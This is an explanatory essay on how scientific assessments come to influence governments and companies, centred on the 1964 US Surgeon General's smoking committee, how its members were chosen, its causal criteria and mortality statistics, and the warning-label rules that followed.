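# When scientific assessments lead governments and companies to act

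## What a scientific assessment is and how it can influence policy

A scientific assessment is a formal, public effort by named experts to judge existing knowledge for decision makers. Governments usually ask for one when a decision depends on research that officials can't weigh for themselves, because there is too much of it or because the researchers disagree. The question might be whether smoking causes lung cancer, or how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The appointed experts read the published work, argue about what it supports and put their names to a joint judgement. The best-known body that does this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988 to review climate research for governments. *The future of Global Environmental Assessments* (Bennett, Reid and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 140 global environmental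 assessments since 1977, with the steepest growth in the past 25 years.

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) defines assessments as formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge and publish it in a form meant to help people make decisions. An assessment is formal if an outsider can tell fairly easily who took part, what they produced and who issued it. The decision makers include companies, research laboratories and campaign groups as well as governments. The definition also covers assessments that include new research, though most of the influential ones mainly weigh research done by others.

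The members of an assessment panel have to say what hundreds of studies, some of them in conflict, mean for someone with a decision to make. In a single study, scientists report what they observed or measured, and other scientists judge the study on that. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), which a committee of the US National Academies wrote for the federal climate science programme, treats assessment as an activity separate from both science and policymaking that needs its own standards of success.

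A minister can ignore private advice, such as a confidential memo, without consequences, but the minister's opponents, the press and the courts can also read a published assessment. Clark and his co-authors left private advice out of their study because they suspected that its influence depends on quite different factors.

An American case shows the difference between an assessment and a regulation. In December 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. EPA's *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases* (2009) names the major assessments of warming and its effects, by the IPCC and two American bodies, as the finding's primary scientific basis. According to the National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), EPA staff condensed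 those assessments into a technical document but expressly left the agency's head to decide whether the effects met the legal test of endangerment. Manufacturers had to act only after further rules set emission limits for cars.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Clark and his co-authors first looked mostly at the content of reports and at what made them believable. After a first round of case studies, they concluded that the science had to be right, but that potential users also had to find an assessment relevant and fair.

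An assessment has salience, or relevance, when the people who could use it think it bears on a decision they face. The organisers of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a 2005 review of how changes in ecosystems affect human well-being, tried to achieve this by writing five separate summaries, four for the treaty bodies that had requested the work and one for business.

An assessment is credible if its users believe its findings are scientifically sound. In 1979 a National Research Council panel estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. A second assessment in 1983 confirmed this range, which gave outsiders more reason to trust it.

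An assessment has legitimacy when its users think the experts produced it fairly and took the users' own interests and views into account. The Millennium organisers drew up a procedure for checking and including Indigenous and local knowledge. Bennett and colleagues write that the organisers recognised that a review of ecosystems without such knowledge would be incomplete and perhaps illegitimate.

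Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all judgements that audiences make. Clark and colleagues stress this because, in their cases, different people saw the same assessment differently. A panel of eminent physicists may seem beyond reproach to other physicists but look like a rich countries' club to a government with no scientist on the panel. A report's credibility and legitimacy can therefore be judged only in relation to a particular audience. The National Academies committee assigned judgements of credibility to scientific experts and judgements of legitimacy to everyone with a stake in the outcome. But a minister or a company lawyer can doubt the science too, usually by looking at the panel's reputation rather than its equations, and such doubts can stop a policy.

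An assessment needs to pass all three tests because failing any one gives a potential user sufficient reason to disregard it. A farmer has no use for a sound and fair forecast that arrives after planting. A government that suspects other governments of using science to gain an advantage can dismiss an excellent report as a manoeuvre. Yet an assessment can pass all three tests and still change nothing, because its readers have already committed to a course, have no workable alternative, or expect their rivals to respond only to power. Clark and colleagues therefore write that reaching a threshold on all three "appeared to be a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for influence.

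The word "appeared" matters because the cases were chosen to develop propositions, not to test them, and the reasoning could be circular. If the main evidence that officials found a report salient is that they used it, then "influential reports are salient" is true by definition. The claim is informative only where someone can establish what an audience thought of an assessment separately from what the audience then did.

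Strengthening one of the three can also weaken another. If a panel takes up a politically contentious question, such as which industries should cut emissions first, more officials will read the answer, but some scientists will think politics has contaminated the work. Giving governments a say over the text can reassure them that the process is fair, but Bennett and colleagues warn that it can also produce vague wording that is little help with specific decisions. Slow, thorough review builds credibility but may make the panel miss its deadline. Choosing members also involves a trade-off, since the strongest researchers in a field are not always the ones the affected governments or companies trust. No set of rules removes these trade-offs, but in an earlier working paper, *Information as Influence* (2002), Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argued that assessments manage them through their rules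 on participation, framing and scope.

### Routes from a report to action

Assessments influence policy most directly by changing what officials believe. An official who learns that a danger is larger, nearer or more certain than it seemed may change policy for that reason alone. Much of this learning seems to happen in meetings. Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017), in *Global environmental assessments*, asked participants in two large assessments how the work had made a difference, and used their answers to describe how the process creates or changes personal contacts, through which ideas then spread. Clark and colleagues went further and advised anyone running an assessment to pay more attention to the process than to the report. If they are right, some of the influence comes before publication, while officials are commenting on drafts and getting to know the authors.

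Companies can act before any law exists. A manufacturer that reads an authoritative finding against its product has to guess what regulators will do in five or ten years, and a factory built today takes longer than that to recover its cost. Developing a substitute early may therefore be the cheaper option, especially if the firm thinks it can do so before its competitors. The assessment changes the firm's forecast of regulation, so it can influence managers who do not care about the harm or doubt that it is real, as long as they expect governments to be persuaded.

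Public pressure works through people who mostly never read the report. Journalists summarise it, campaigners quote a number or a phrase from it, and politicians find inaction harder to defend. Findings that keep their meaning when shortened are more likely to have influence this way.

The remaining route is a legal trigger, a rule that requires or permits action once an assessment makes a certain finding. Some triggers are close to automatic, as when a statute requires an agency to list any substance that a named scientific body has classified as a cause of cancer. Others leave room for an official's judgement, as with the American finding on greenhouse gases. That process began in 1999, when 19 organisations petitioned EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles under section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that such gases are air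 pollutants under the act. EPA then found that the gases endanger health and welfare, and that new vehicles contribute to the problem, since the vehicles and engines covered by the section produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and just over 23% of America's. Together, these two findings gave the agency its legal basis for emission standards.

That basis lasted until 12 February 2026, when EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the finding and every vehicle standard that rested on it. EPA's main argument was that, under its new reading of section 202(a), it has no authority to regulate vehicles in order to address global climate change. It also argued that the standards could have no material effect on the climate. The IPCC had not withdrawn its conclusions. A statute that requires action in response to a scientific finding can give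 an assessment more influence than persuasion would, but a government can remove that influence by reinterpreting the statute, without showing that the science is wrong.

### Two pictures of how policymakers use science

Most talk of "informing" policy rests on a simple model, the rational-actor view. Policymakers have goals and a list of options. They want to know what each option would cost and achieve, so they put clear questions to scientists and use the answers to choose the best option. On this view, an assessment is a reply to a question, and if no action follows, the likely reasons are that the answer was uncertain, unclear or irrelevant.

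A rival account of policymaking starts from the fact that officials have little time and attention, so they settle for options that are good enough and rely on rules of thumb. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems, solutions and political events run in largely separate streams. Campaigners and researchers press problems on the government, specialists hold favoured solutions ready, sometimes for decades, and elections and crises occur regardless of either. Policy changes in the short periods when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political moment coincide. An assessment may help to define the problem or provide evidence for a solution, but one that arrives at the wrong moment will have little effect, however good it is.

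If policymakers seek answers from assessments, their response should change when the findings change. If they instead need an opportunity to act, a finding could go unused for years and then suddenly influence policy, even though it has barely changed.

Early American climate policy seems at first to clearly support the second view. The National Academies committee traces official warnings to 1965, when a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee linked human activity to rising carbon dioxide and future warming. More reports followed in the 1970s, then the 1979 warming estimate and its confirmation in 1983. Congress funded research, and the House held hearings through the 1980s, but the Senate took up the subject only after an international conference in Villach, Austria, in 1985. The Global Climate Protection Act followed in 1987.

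The findings had changed, though. The 1983 panel expected carbon dioxide to double in the second half of the twenty-first century, and regarded the problem as manageable if governments began to address it then. The scientists at Villach announced that warming greater than any in human history could come in the first half of the century. A senator guided only by the evidence would have had good reason to pay more attention in 1986 than in 1983. What happened next fits the rational-actor model less well. Congress and the White House had the same reports but wanted different things. The 1987 act authorised EPA and the State Department to develop climate policy, but the Reagan and first Bush administrations blunted it by keeping control of the subject inside the executive office.

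### Action after a report and action because of it

Laws and treaties often follow assessments, and people who worked on the assessments tend to see a connection. Kowarsch, Jabbour and colleagues wrote in *A road map for global environmental assessments* (2017) that the IPCC's work "informed and catalysed support for" the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate. One of them, the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, credited the IPCC in large part with bringing carbon pricing into the political mainstream, in a press release on the German science news service idw. Edenhofer had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, so he saw events closely but also had an interest in the IPCC being seen as influential.

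Whether a report caused an action depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the report. A law can follow a report for other reasons. New measurements may alarm officials directly, so that the assessment and the law both result from the same discovery. A government may commission a review because it already intends to act and wants political cover. An election may bring in a party that had already promised the law. A report can also have a partial effect, since without it the same law might have passed three years later or with a weaker target. Even when no new law follows, a report may have prevented the repeal of an old one.

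The National Academies committee thought it "virtually impossible" to separate an assessment's effect on decision makers from the effects of economic analysis and of social and political pressures. That is probably too pessimistic as a general rule, because documents sometimes show what officials planned before a report appeared, and some governments or firms received a report while comparable ones did not. But the warning fully applies when only the dates are known. The strongest-looking pair in the table below is the 1985 ozone assessment and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting ozone-destroying chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Bennett and colleagues call it arguably the high-water mark for global assessments, and add that later environmental agreements have not brought enough action within countries. A short gap between report and action is no better evidence of influence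 than a long one, because officials who act within weeks had often prepared the measure beforehand.

| Report | Question | Official action that followed |
|---|---|---|
| US Surgeon General's advisory committee, January 1964 | Does smoking cause disease? | Federal Trade Commission rule on cigarette warnings, June 1964; labelling act, July 1965 |
| International ozone assessment, 1985 | How far could CFCs and other gases change the ozone layer? | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |
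| Ozone Trends Panel, March 1988 | Has ozone already declined, and are CFCs the cause? | Agreement in London to phase out CFCs, June 1990 |
| IPCC first assessment, 1990 | Are human emissions changing the climate? | UN opens treaty negotiations, December 1990; climate convention, May 1992 |
| IPCC second assessment, 1995 | The same, with impacts and economics | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 |
| Stern Review, October 2006 | What would climate change cost, compared with preventing it? | UK Climate Change Act, November 2008 |
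| IPCC fourth assessment, 2007 | How certain is human-caused warming, and what will it do? | EPA endangerment finding, December 2009 |
| IPCC fifth assessment, 2013–14 | The same, with limits on total emissions | Paris Agreement, December 2015 |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer on glyphosate, March 2015 | Can this weedkiller cause cancer? | California adds it to its list of carcinogens, July 2017 |
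| IPCC special report on 1.5°C, October 2018 | What would 1.5°C of warming do, and what would it take to stop there? | UK net-zero law, June 2019 |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | What can general-purpose AI do, and what are its risks? | Statement at the Paris AI summit, February 2025 |

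## Choosing members and a standard of proof: the 1964 smoking committee

American health officials had blamed cigarettes for lung cancer years before the 1964 committee did. In June 1956 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two federal research institutes set up a study group of six scientists, who reviewed 16 studies from five countries and concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. Surgeon General Leroy Burney, the head of the US Public Health Service, announced on 12 July 1957 that the evidence increasingly pointed to excessive smoking as one cause of the disease. In 1959 he called smoking the main factor in the rise of lung cancer. Britain's Royal College of Physicians, a professional body, spent almost three years on its review and reported early in 1962 that cigarettes cause lung cancer and bronchitis.

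Yet in a 1962 Gallup survey, only 38% of Americans said smoking caused lung cancer. LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber (2024), in *Clearing the Air*, describe how the tobacco companies had dismissed the findings as mere statistics. (Charles LeMaistre and Emmanuel Farber sat on the 1964 committee, and Donald Shopland, then 18, worked for its staff.) The companies held the evidence to Koch's postulates, nineteenth-century rules for proving that a germ causes an infection, one of which requires the germ to be present in every case. Smoking fails that test because some people who have never smoked get lung cancer. The companies would probably respond the same way to another panel that offered no standard of proof of its own.

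Critics could also attack the sponsors of the earlier work. The American Cancer Society had helped to set up the 1956 study group, and its researchers ran one of the largest studies of smokers' deaths, so a sceptic could say that campaigners were judging their own research. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, joined the industry in disputing Burney's 1959 statement. When the British report appeared, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, had a rebuttal ready because its public relations firm had learned from English associates what to expect. The British government took no action on the report.

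In June 1961, four American health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking, and the White House turned them down. The new Surgeon General, Luther Terry, then sent two proposals to his department, where they sat for months. In May 1962, a reporter asked Kennedy at a press conference whether he accepted that smoking caused disease. Kennedy replied that the matter was sensitive and the stock market was already in enough difficulty, and promised to answer later. Two weeks later, Terry announced an expert committee.

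### Who could serve

Terry let the parties to the dispute help choose the committee's members. On 24 July 1962 he met representatives of the Tobacco Institute, the American Medical Association, four other medical and health bodies and three federal offices. They agreed that the committee would assess only the hazard and leave any recommendations to a planned second phase, and that nobody who had taken a public position on smoking could serve. Three days later they had a list of 155 scientists and doctors. Each organisation could strike any name without giving a reason, and 150 names remained.

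LeMaistre and his co-authors write that the five missing names did not meet the agreed criteria. They cite Peter Hamill, the Public Health Service doctor who ran the selection, as saying that the tobacco representatives asked for nobody's removal. In *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions* (1964), the first part of its report, the committee confirmed that every organisation had a veto but did not say who had used it. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* mentions that the Tobacco Institute helped nominate members but does not mention a veto. These accounts are compatible, but the claim that the industry struck nobody rests on Hamill's word, and because organisations did not have to give reasons, there was probably little written record. The industry may have had little need to object. Shopland told the Cancer History Project, in an interview for the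 report's sixtieth anniversary, that the rule against public positions had already excluded nearly everyone who had done research on smoking and health.

Hamill narrowed the list to 69 and approached his choices. He looked for intelligence, readiness to work and an open mind, and made sure to include two men whom the industry's research body had proposed. Several candidates declined. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, Hamill took seven members from the original list, and all the nominating organisations then approved three more. Terry and Kennedy accepted his ten. The members included two pathologists, a surgeon who also worked on genetics, a chemist, a pharmacologist, an epidemiologist (a specialist in patterns of disease across populations) and the Harvard statistician William Cochran. None was a psychologist or social scientist, and five smoked cigarettes.

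The rule had critics from the start. David Rutstein, who taught preventive medicine at Harvard, complained to the White House in August 1962 that the government was holding a popularity contest. He argued that almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand, so the government should pick the best scientists regardless. Members of the public worried that the committee would favor the tobacco industry. A couple from Minnesota asked Terry how it could be impartial if the industry had nominated some of its members.

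Terry's office enforced the rule even against its own staff. It had named Herman Kraybill, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute, as the committee's executive director. Kraybill then told a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests tobacco is a health hazard", a weaker claim than the Surgeon General had made in 1959. The industry's public relations firm circulated the remark to its clients, and Kraybill lost the post before the committee first met in November 1962. Nobody replaced him, so Hamill did both jobs for nine months, until exhaustion and three ruptured discs in his neck forced him to take leave.

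### Five criteria for a cause

The decisive experiment would have required making some people smoke for decades and preventing others from smoking, so the committee could not run it. Its main evidence came from studies of populations, in which smokers and non-smokers also differ in other ways. In June 1963 Hamill took a few epidemiologists and statisticians to Saratoga Springs, New York, to work out when such evidence justifies the word "cause". By his account, Reuel Stallones, an epidemiologist from Berkeley, wrote four criteria on the inside of a Lucky Strike packet over dinner on the third day, and the others added a fifth.

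The committee adopted all five criteria. It wrote that statistics alone cannot prove a cause, that inferring cause from association takes judgement, and that no single criterion is enough for that judgement. The members did not use "cause" to mean that smoking always produces cancer or that nothing else does.

Consistency means that different investigators, using different methods, find the same association. The committee compared two kinds of study. Retrospective studies start with patients and ask whether they smoked more than similar people without the disease. Prospective studies record people's smoking habits first and then track their deaths and the causes. The committee wrote in its cancer chapter that all 29 retrospective studies of lung cancer had found an association with cigarettes, but in its summary it excepted one study of women. All seven prospective studies also found the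 association. The retrospective studies had many faults, but these differed from study to study, and the members thought it hard to imagine a single bias that affected them all.

Strength is the size of the difference in risk. Average cigarette smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers had at least twenty times the risk.

Specificity is how well the exposure predicts the disease and how well the disease predicts the exposure. The link between smoking and lung cancer met this criterion less comfortably than the others. About a tenth of cases occurred in non-smokers, and critics said that a habit linked with so many different diseases could hardly be the specific cause of one. The committee replied that smoke contains many substances, which might well cause several kinds of damage, and that smokers did not have higher death rates from every cause.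 It also pointed out that smoking was associated with about 90% of lung cancer in men. The members admitted that they could not fully separate specificity from the strength of the association, and much of their argument for specificity repeats their argument for strength.

A cause must also come before its effect. Men typically began to smoke in their late teens and developed lung cancer decades later. The committee could not rule out that the first abnormal cells were present before a man started smoking, but it knew of no evidence for this.

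Coherence means that the causal explanation fits the other known facts about the disease. Annual lung cancer deaths in the United States had risen from under 3,000 in 1930 to 41,000 in 1962, after a steep rise in cigarette smoking. Women had taken up cigarettes later than men and had far less lung cancer. Risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked per day and was lower in people who had stopped. The pathologist Oscar Auerbach had examined the airways of dead patients and found abnormal cells that were rare in non-smokers and more common the more a person had smoked.

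Some evidence did not fit well with the idea that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco tar caused cancer on the skin of mice, but nobody had produced lung cancer in animals with smoke or tar, except possibly in dogs. One major British study had found no link between inhaling and lung cancer, although four others had found one. Americans also had less lung cancer than expected from their cigarette consumption. The committee thought this might be partly because they threw away longer butts than the British, averaging 30.9 mm compared with 18.7 mm.

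### What the pooled deaths showed

The seven prospective studies had enrolled 1,123,000 men with usable smoking histories, of whom 37,391 had died. *Prospective Studies of Male Populations*, the report's chapter on mortality, describes how investigators took down each man's smoking habits and age and later obtained death certificates. From these the committee calculated a mortality ratio for each disease:

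mortality ratio = observed deaths among smokers ÷ expected deaths among smokers

Expected deaths are those the smokers would have suffered if they had died at the same rate as non-smokers of the same age. For lung cancer, 170.3 deaths were expected and 1,833 were observed, a ratio of 10.8 and an excess of about 1,663 deaths.

| Cause of death | Expected | Observed | Mortality ratio | Excess deaths | Share of all excess deaths |
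|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 170.3 | 1,833 | 10.8 | 1,663 | 16% |
| Bronchitis and emphysema | 89.5 | 546 | 6.1 | 457 | 4% |
| Cancer of the larynx | 14.0 | 75 | 5.4 | 61 | 1% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6,430.7 | 11,177 | 1.7 | 4,746 | 45% |
| All causes | 15,653.9 | 26,223 | 1.68 | 10,569 | 100% |

The ratio measures how strongly smoking is associated with a disease, but it is a poor guide to how many people are affected. Coronary disease had a ratio of only 1.7, but it was so common that it accounted for nearly three times as many excess deaths as lung cancer.

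A ratio above 1 does not by itself show that smoking caused the extra deaths, because the calculation adjusted only for age. One study also matched smokers with non-smokers on height, education, religion, drinking, residence and exposure to hazards at work. Over 22 months, 1.64% of the smokers and 0.88% of the non-smokers died, so the matched factors did not explain the gap. Many of the men originally approached had never replied, and the committee estimated that this alone might produce a ratio of about 1.3. A bias of that size could explain little of a ratio of 10.8 but much of a ratio of 1.7. Pooling gave the largest studies the most weight, so as a check the committee took the median of the seven separate lung cancer ratios, which was 11.7. All seven studies were of men, so none of these figures applied to women.

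### Fisher's genes and other explanations

R. A. Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, accepted that smoking and lung cancer were associated but denied that this showed smoking was the cause. He suggested that the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Studies of twins gave him some support, since identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. If he was right, giving up cigarettes would not protect anyone from the disease.

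The committee answered that the twin studies concerned smoking and provided almost no evidence about cancer. Lung cancer had also multiplied within a few decades in many countries, much faster than human genes can change. Fisher's theory needed further assumptions to explain why people who quit had a lower risk, and why pipe and cigar smokers tended to get cancer of the mouth or larynx while cigarette smokers tended to get lung cancer. The members conceded that people who manage to quit may differ genetically from those who can't, which weakens the evidence from former smokers. They concluded that genes played a minor part compared with smoking.

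A further reply came from a 1959 paper by the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, on which the committee drew. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that an inherited trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by R. If a share p of smokers and a smaller share q of non-smokers have the trait, smokers will get the disease more often by a factor of

(1 + p(R − 1)) ÷ (1 + q(R − 1)).

However large R is, this factor is always less than p ÷ q, so to produce a ninefold difference in risk, the trait must be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 60% of smokers had it, fewer than 7% of non-smokers could. Nobody had found such a trait. One could still exist, but anyone who proposes it must say what it is and show that it is distributed this unevenly. For coronary disease, where the ratio is 1.7, a hidden trait would have to be only about twice as common among smokers,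 which is much easier to believe.

Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, argued that studies of hospital patients would be misleading if smokers with lung cancer were more likely to enter hospital than non-smokers with the disease. But nearly all lung cancer patients went to hospital, as Berkson conceded. Other critics suspected that patients who knew they had lung cancer exaggerated their past smoking. One study had accidentally tested this, because some of its patients had been wrongly diagnosed with lung cancer when they were interviewed. Their smoking histories resembled those of the comparison group, not those of the patients who had the disease.

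Air pollution was a more serious alternative explanation, because city dwellers had more lung cancer. But smokers had a much higher risk than non-smokers both in cities and in the country. The committee accepted that pollution might add to the risk, and cited an unpublished estimate that it caused a third of men's lung cancer deaths in Belfast and a quarter in Dublin, with cigarettes causing the rest.

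### The ultimatum of May 1963

Terry had hoped for a report within about six months, but he had told the members at each of their first three meetings that nobody would impose a deadline. In March 1963 they agreed to aim for the end of the year. On 4 May his deputy on the committee, Assistant Surgeon General James Hundley, told them that they had to finish at once. LeMaistre and his co-authors recall Hundley saying that either Public Health Service staff could write the report for the committee's approval, or the members could stop their inquiry and sign what they had. The cancer chapter did not yet exist, and the meeting that produced the five criteria was a month away.

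The members sent Hundley out of the room. He gave way when they called him back and told him that all ten would resign that day and explain why at a press conference unless they could write every word themselves.

Hundley's minutes mention neither his two choices nor any threat. They record a useful private discussion, after which the end of the year seemed a reasonable target. Stanhope Bayne-Jones, who spoke for the other members that day, gave a mild account in a 1966 interview, but he remembered Hundley saying that the staff would do the report if the committee couldn't. Hamill, in interviews in 1969 and 1970, also remembered the threat to hand the report to the staff, and said that Hundley had told him of pressure from the White House. The attempted takeover is therefore fairly well attested, but the evidence for the threat to resign is mainly what LeMaistre and Farber remembered some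 four decades later. Who wanted the report so quickly remains unknown. Kennedy told reporters on 22 May that he expected it very soon, but he seems to have accepted the year-end date once his health secretary reported it a week later.

The members met that deadline with difficulty. Shopland recalled that the cancer chapter was in disarray by late summer. Walter Burdette, the surgeon and geneticist in charge of it, had put too much weight on heredity. Leonard Schuman, the epidemiologist, took 30 days off from his university to rework the chapter.

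Terry released the report on Saturday 11 January 1964. The National Library of Medicine says he chose a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market and to get the most coverage in the Sunday papers. More than 200 reporters came to the State Department to hear him, according to *Blowing Smoke*, an online exhibition by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society.

The committee found that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and far outweighs all other factors. For women, it wrote only that the less extensive data "point in the same direction". *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, from the US public health agency CDC, describes this as a finding of probable cause. The committee also concluded that smoking causes cancer of the larynx in men and is the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. It found the evidence on emphysema insufficient. It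 considered causation unproven for coronary disease, but said that for public health purposes it was wiser to assume causation than to wait for certainty. Overall, it judged smoking a serious enough hazard "to warrant appropriate remedial action".

### What excluding specialists gained and cost

The ten members took 13 months and, with their staff, went through some 7,000 studies. They reached much the same verdict on lung cancer as the 1956 study group had reached after only six two-day conferences. Michael Shimkin, who had served on the 1956 group, joked that the new committee was a Flat Earth Committee, which would examine all the evidence that the world was flat before finding that it was round.

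Choosing members this way helped others see the verdict as impartial. Time's *Smoking*, a 1964 news story, reported that almost everybody had expected the conclusion, and described its source, a unanimous and impartial committee with the government's full authority, as more significant. The Tobacco Institute had helped to write the rules and could have struck any name off the list, and the tobacco companies later praised Terry's fairness. They could still attack the reasoning, but would have found it hard to call the panel hostile. The members' inexperience may also have improved the reasoning, because they had no reputation in the field to rely on and so had to set out their standard of proof and answer the objections one by one.

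It is hard to say how much of this came from excluding specialists. The 1964 committee also had official backing, newer evidence and explicit criteria, any of which might have made a panel of known experts more persuasive than the 1957 and 1962 panels.

The most obvious drawback of the rule on public positions was delay. Shopland said that the members did not know the data and spent their first two meetings working out what to do. Kraybill's dismissal left the staff without a director for the rest of the project. It is less clear that the rule harmed the findings. The committee's best-known misjudgement was to call smoking a habituation rather than an addiction. It followed its pharmacologist, Maurice Seevers, an authority on habit-forming drugs, who applied the World Health Organization's definition of the time. A psychologist might have challenged him, but the rule did not exclude psychologists.

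Excluding these specialists did little harm, partly because they took part in other ways. The committee used 155 consultants. Auerbach went through his slides with its cancer subcommittee in Toronto in May 1963, and investigators from several of the prospective studies reran their figures at Cochran's request. People who had made up their minds about smoking could supply evidence and answer questions, but not vote.

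Rutstein's objection is still reasonable in general. As the evidence on a question becomes clearer, more of the experts on it will have taken public positions, so a rule against such positions excludes more expertise when the answer is least in doubt. Terry could apply the rule and still find qualified members because judging the smoking evidence took skills in statistics, pathology and chemistry that many scientists had acquired on other problems.

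## Separating the finding from the remedy: what followed the smoking report

The 1964 committee settled on the words "appropriate remedial action" last. At their final meeting, in December 1963, the ten members had half a sentence calling cigarettes a health hazard of sufficient importance to warrant action, but after about 20 minutes they still couldn't agree on what action to call for. LeMaistre and colleagues recall that Charles LeMaistre then suggested the phrase and that the others were too exhausted to keep looking. The members could hardly have been more specific, because recommendations were reserved for a second phase under the July 1962 agreement.

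The health organisations whose request began the process had first asked for remedies as well. In June 1961 they wrote to President Kennedy requesting a commission that would recommend ways to protect the public, weigh the costs against the benefits and interfere as little as possible with industry's freedom. In his announcement a year later, Terry still promised any appropriate recommendations. The organisations that met him that July left remedies to a second phase, reasoning that these would require people with other skills and that many of the possible measures would fall to agencies outside the health field. They put off deciding how that phase would work, and who would sit on it, until the first had finished.

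### The second phase that never met

When reporters asked Terry on 11 January 1964 what the remedial action would be, he replied that nobody had developed recommendations and that he could not say when anyone would. An AP story from that day, *Also Linked To Other Ailments*, reported that he also said his agency would move promptly to recommend specific steps. He adopted the report as the Public Health Service's official position on 27 January, and nobody appointed a second committee.

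LeMaistre and his co-authors blame the politics of 1964 for the fact that the second phase never happened. Kennedy, who had approved the study, was dead. Lyndon Johnson needed the votes of tobacco-state congressmen for the Civil Rights Act, and his friend and lawyer Abe Fortas had been lobbying for Philip Morris. This explanation is plausible, but they cite no document cancelling the second phase. CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) puts more weight on how narrowly officials saw their job. Anthony Celebrezze, the health secretary, had said in 1962 that the federal government had no business telling citizens to stop smoking. Kennedy was still president then and the committee had not yet met, so the second phase probably never had much support from the department that would have run it.

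### For and against keeping them apart

The committee adopted only conclusions that all ten members supported, and it dropped many that some of them held strongly. The members could reach unanimity on lung cancer by arguing about evidence. But as doctors and scientists, several of them smokers, they would have had no special authority on whether to restrict advertising or raise taxes, and they would probably have disagreed. Any recommendation would also have required weighing the harm of smoking against its benefits. The committee believed there were benefits, mainly for mental health, but declined to weigh them because it knew of no way to measure them.

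Separation also lets people accept a finding without accepting a policy. A senator who dislikes advertising rules doesn't need to dispute the science if the scientists have not asked for such rules. The tobacco companies had attacked the earlier reports at once, but they left this one almost unchallenged for several weeks. LeMaistre and his co-authors attribute this to the depth of the review, and suspect that the companies also wanted to keep the subject out of the news.

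The companies worked on remedies instead. Eighteen days after the report came out, George Weissman, the president of Philip Morris, advised his chairman against a frontal attack. He proposed that the industry itself seek "a mild federal labeling" act to head off action by the states. Lawyers for the six largest manufacturers met almost daily for a year, drafting bills and supplying friendly congressmen with questions and statements. The main argument against separating the finding from the remedy is that a finding alone leaves the choice of remedy to whoever is best prepared, and in 1964 the manufacturers were very well prepared.

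Recommendations from the committee might not have helped much. Britain's Royal College of Physicians had put findings and remedies in the same report in 1962. The measures it asked the government for included restrictions on advertising, higher cigarette taxes and limits on smoking in public places. The government did little at first. It banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, more than five years before the United States did, but British packs carried no health warning until 1971, five years after American ones. On this evidence, combining findings with remedies neither sped up policy nor slowed it down.

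### The Federal Trade Commission's rule

When the report appeared, no statute, administrative ruling or court decision required a health warning on cigarettes, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*. The committee's finding therefore had no automatic legal effect. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1963 that cigarettes were not a hazardous substance under the 1960 labelling law.

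The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, was the agency that acted. It had brought cases against every major cigarette company in the 1940s over health claims, and it had already asked the Public Health Service for technical guidance on cigarette labels before Terry's committee existed. Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon had been pressing it to require warnings, and her aide Michael Pertschuk worked directly with Philip Elman at the FTC. A week after the report came out, the FTC announced it would write rules. Pertschuk recalled decades later that Johnson had telephoned the FTC's chairman, who wavered over the weekend of the report's release before deciding to go ahead.

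The FTC issued its rule on 22 June 1964. Cigarette packs would have to carry a warning from January 1965 and advertisements from July, unless circumstances had changed by then. The FTC argued that an advertisement is deceptive if it promotes the pleasure of a product and leaves out a serious danger. The committee had found that smoking kills. Without that authoritative finding, the manufacturers could have answered that they had nothing to disclose.

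The FTC had to supply the legal argument for its cigarette rule, and parts of that argument were shaky. In the law review note *Trade Regulation*, Ravech (1964) objected that cigarette makers promised only enjoyment and that the FTC's precedents on omissions did not clearly cover such a case. The FTC had also begun issuing industry-wide rules only in 1963, for products such as sleeping bags and binoculars, and it was unclear whether Congress had given it the power to do so. Ravech still expected the courts to uphold the rule if Congress did nothing.

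### Congress takes half the rule

A House committee opened hearings on cigarette bills the day after the FTC acted. In August the committee's chairman asked for a delay, and the FTC postponed the rule until July 1965. That month Congress passed the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965), which required every pack sold from January 1966 to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The act barred anyone, including the states, from requiring any other health statement on a pack. Until July 1969, it also barred anyone from requiring a health statement in cigarette advertising.

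Weissman got nearly everything he wanted. The committee had found that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men, but the label said only that smoking "may be" hazardous and didn't mention cancer or death. One of the law's declared purposes was to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" regulations.

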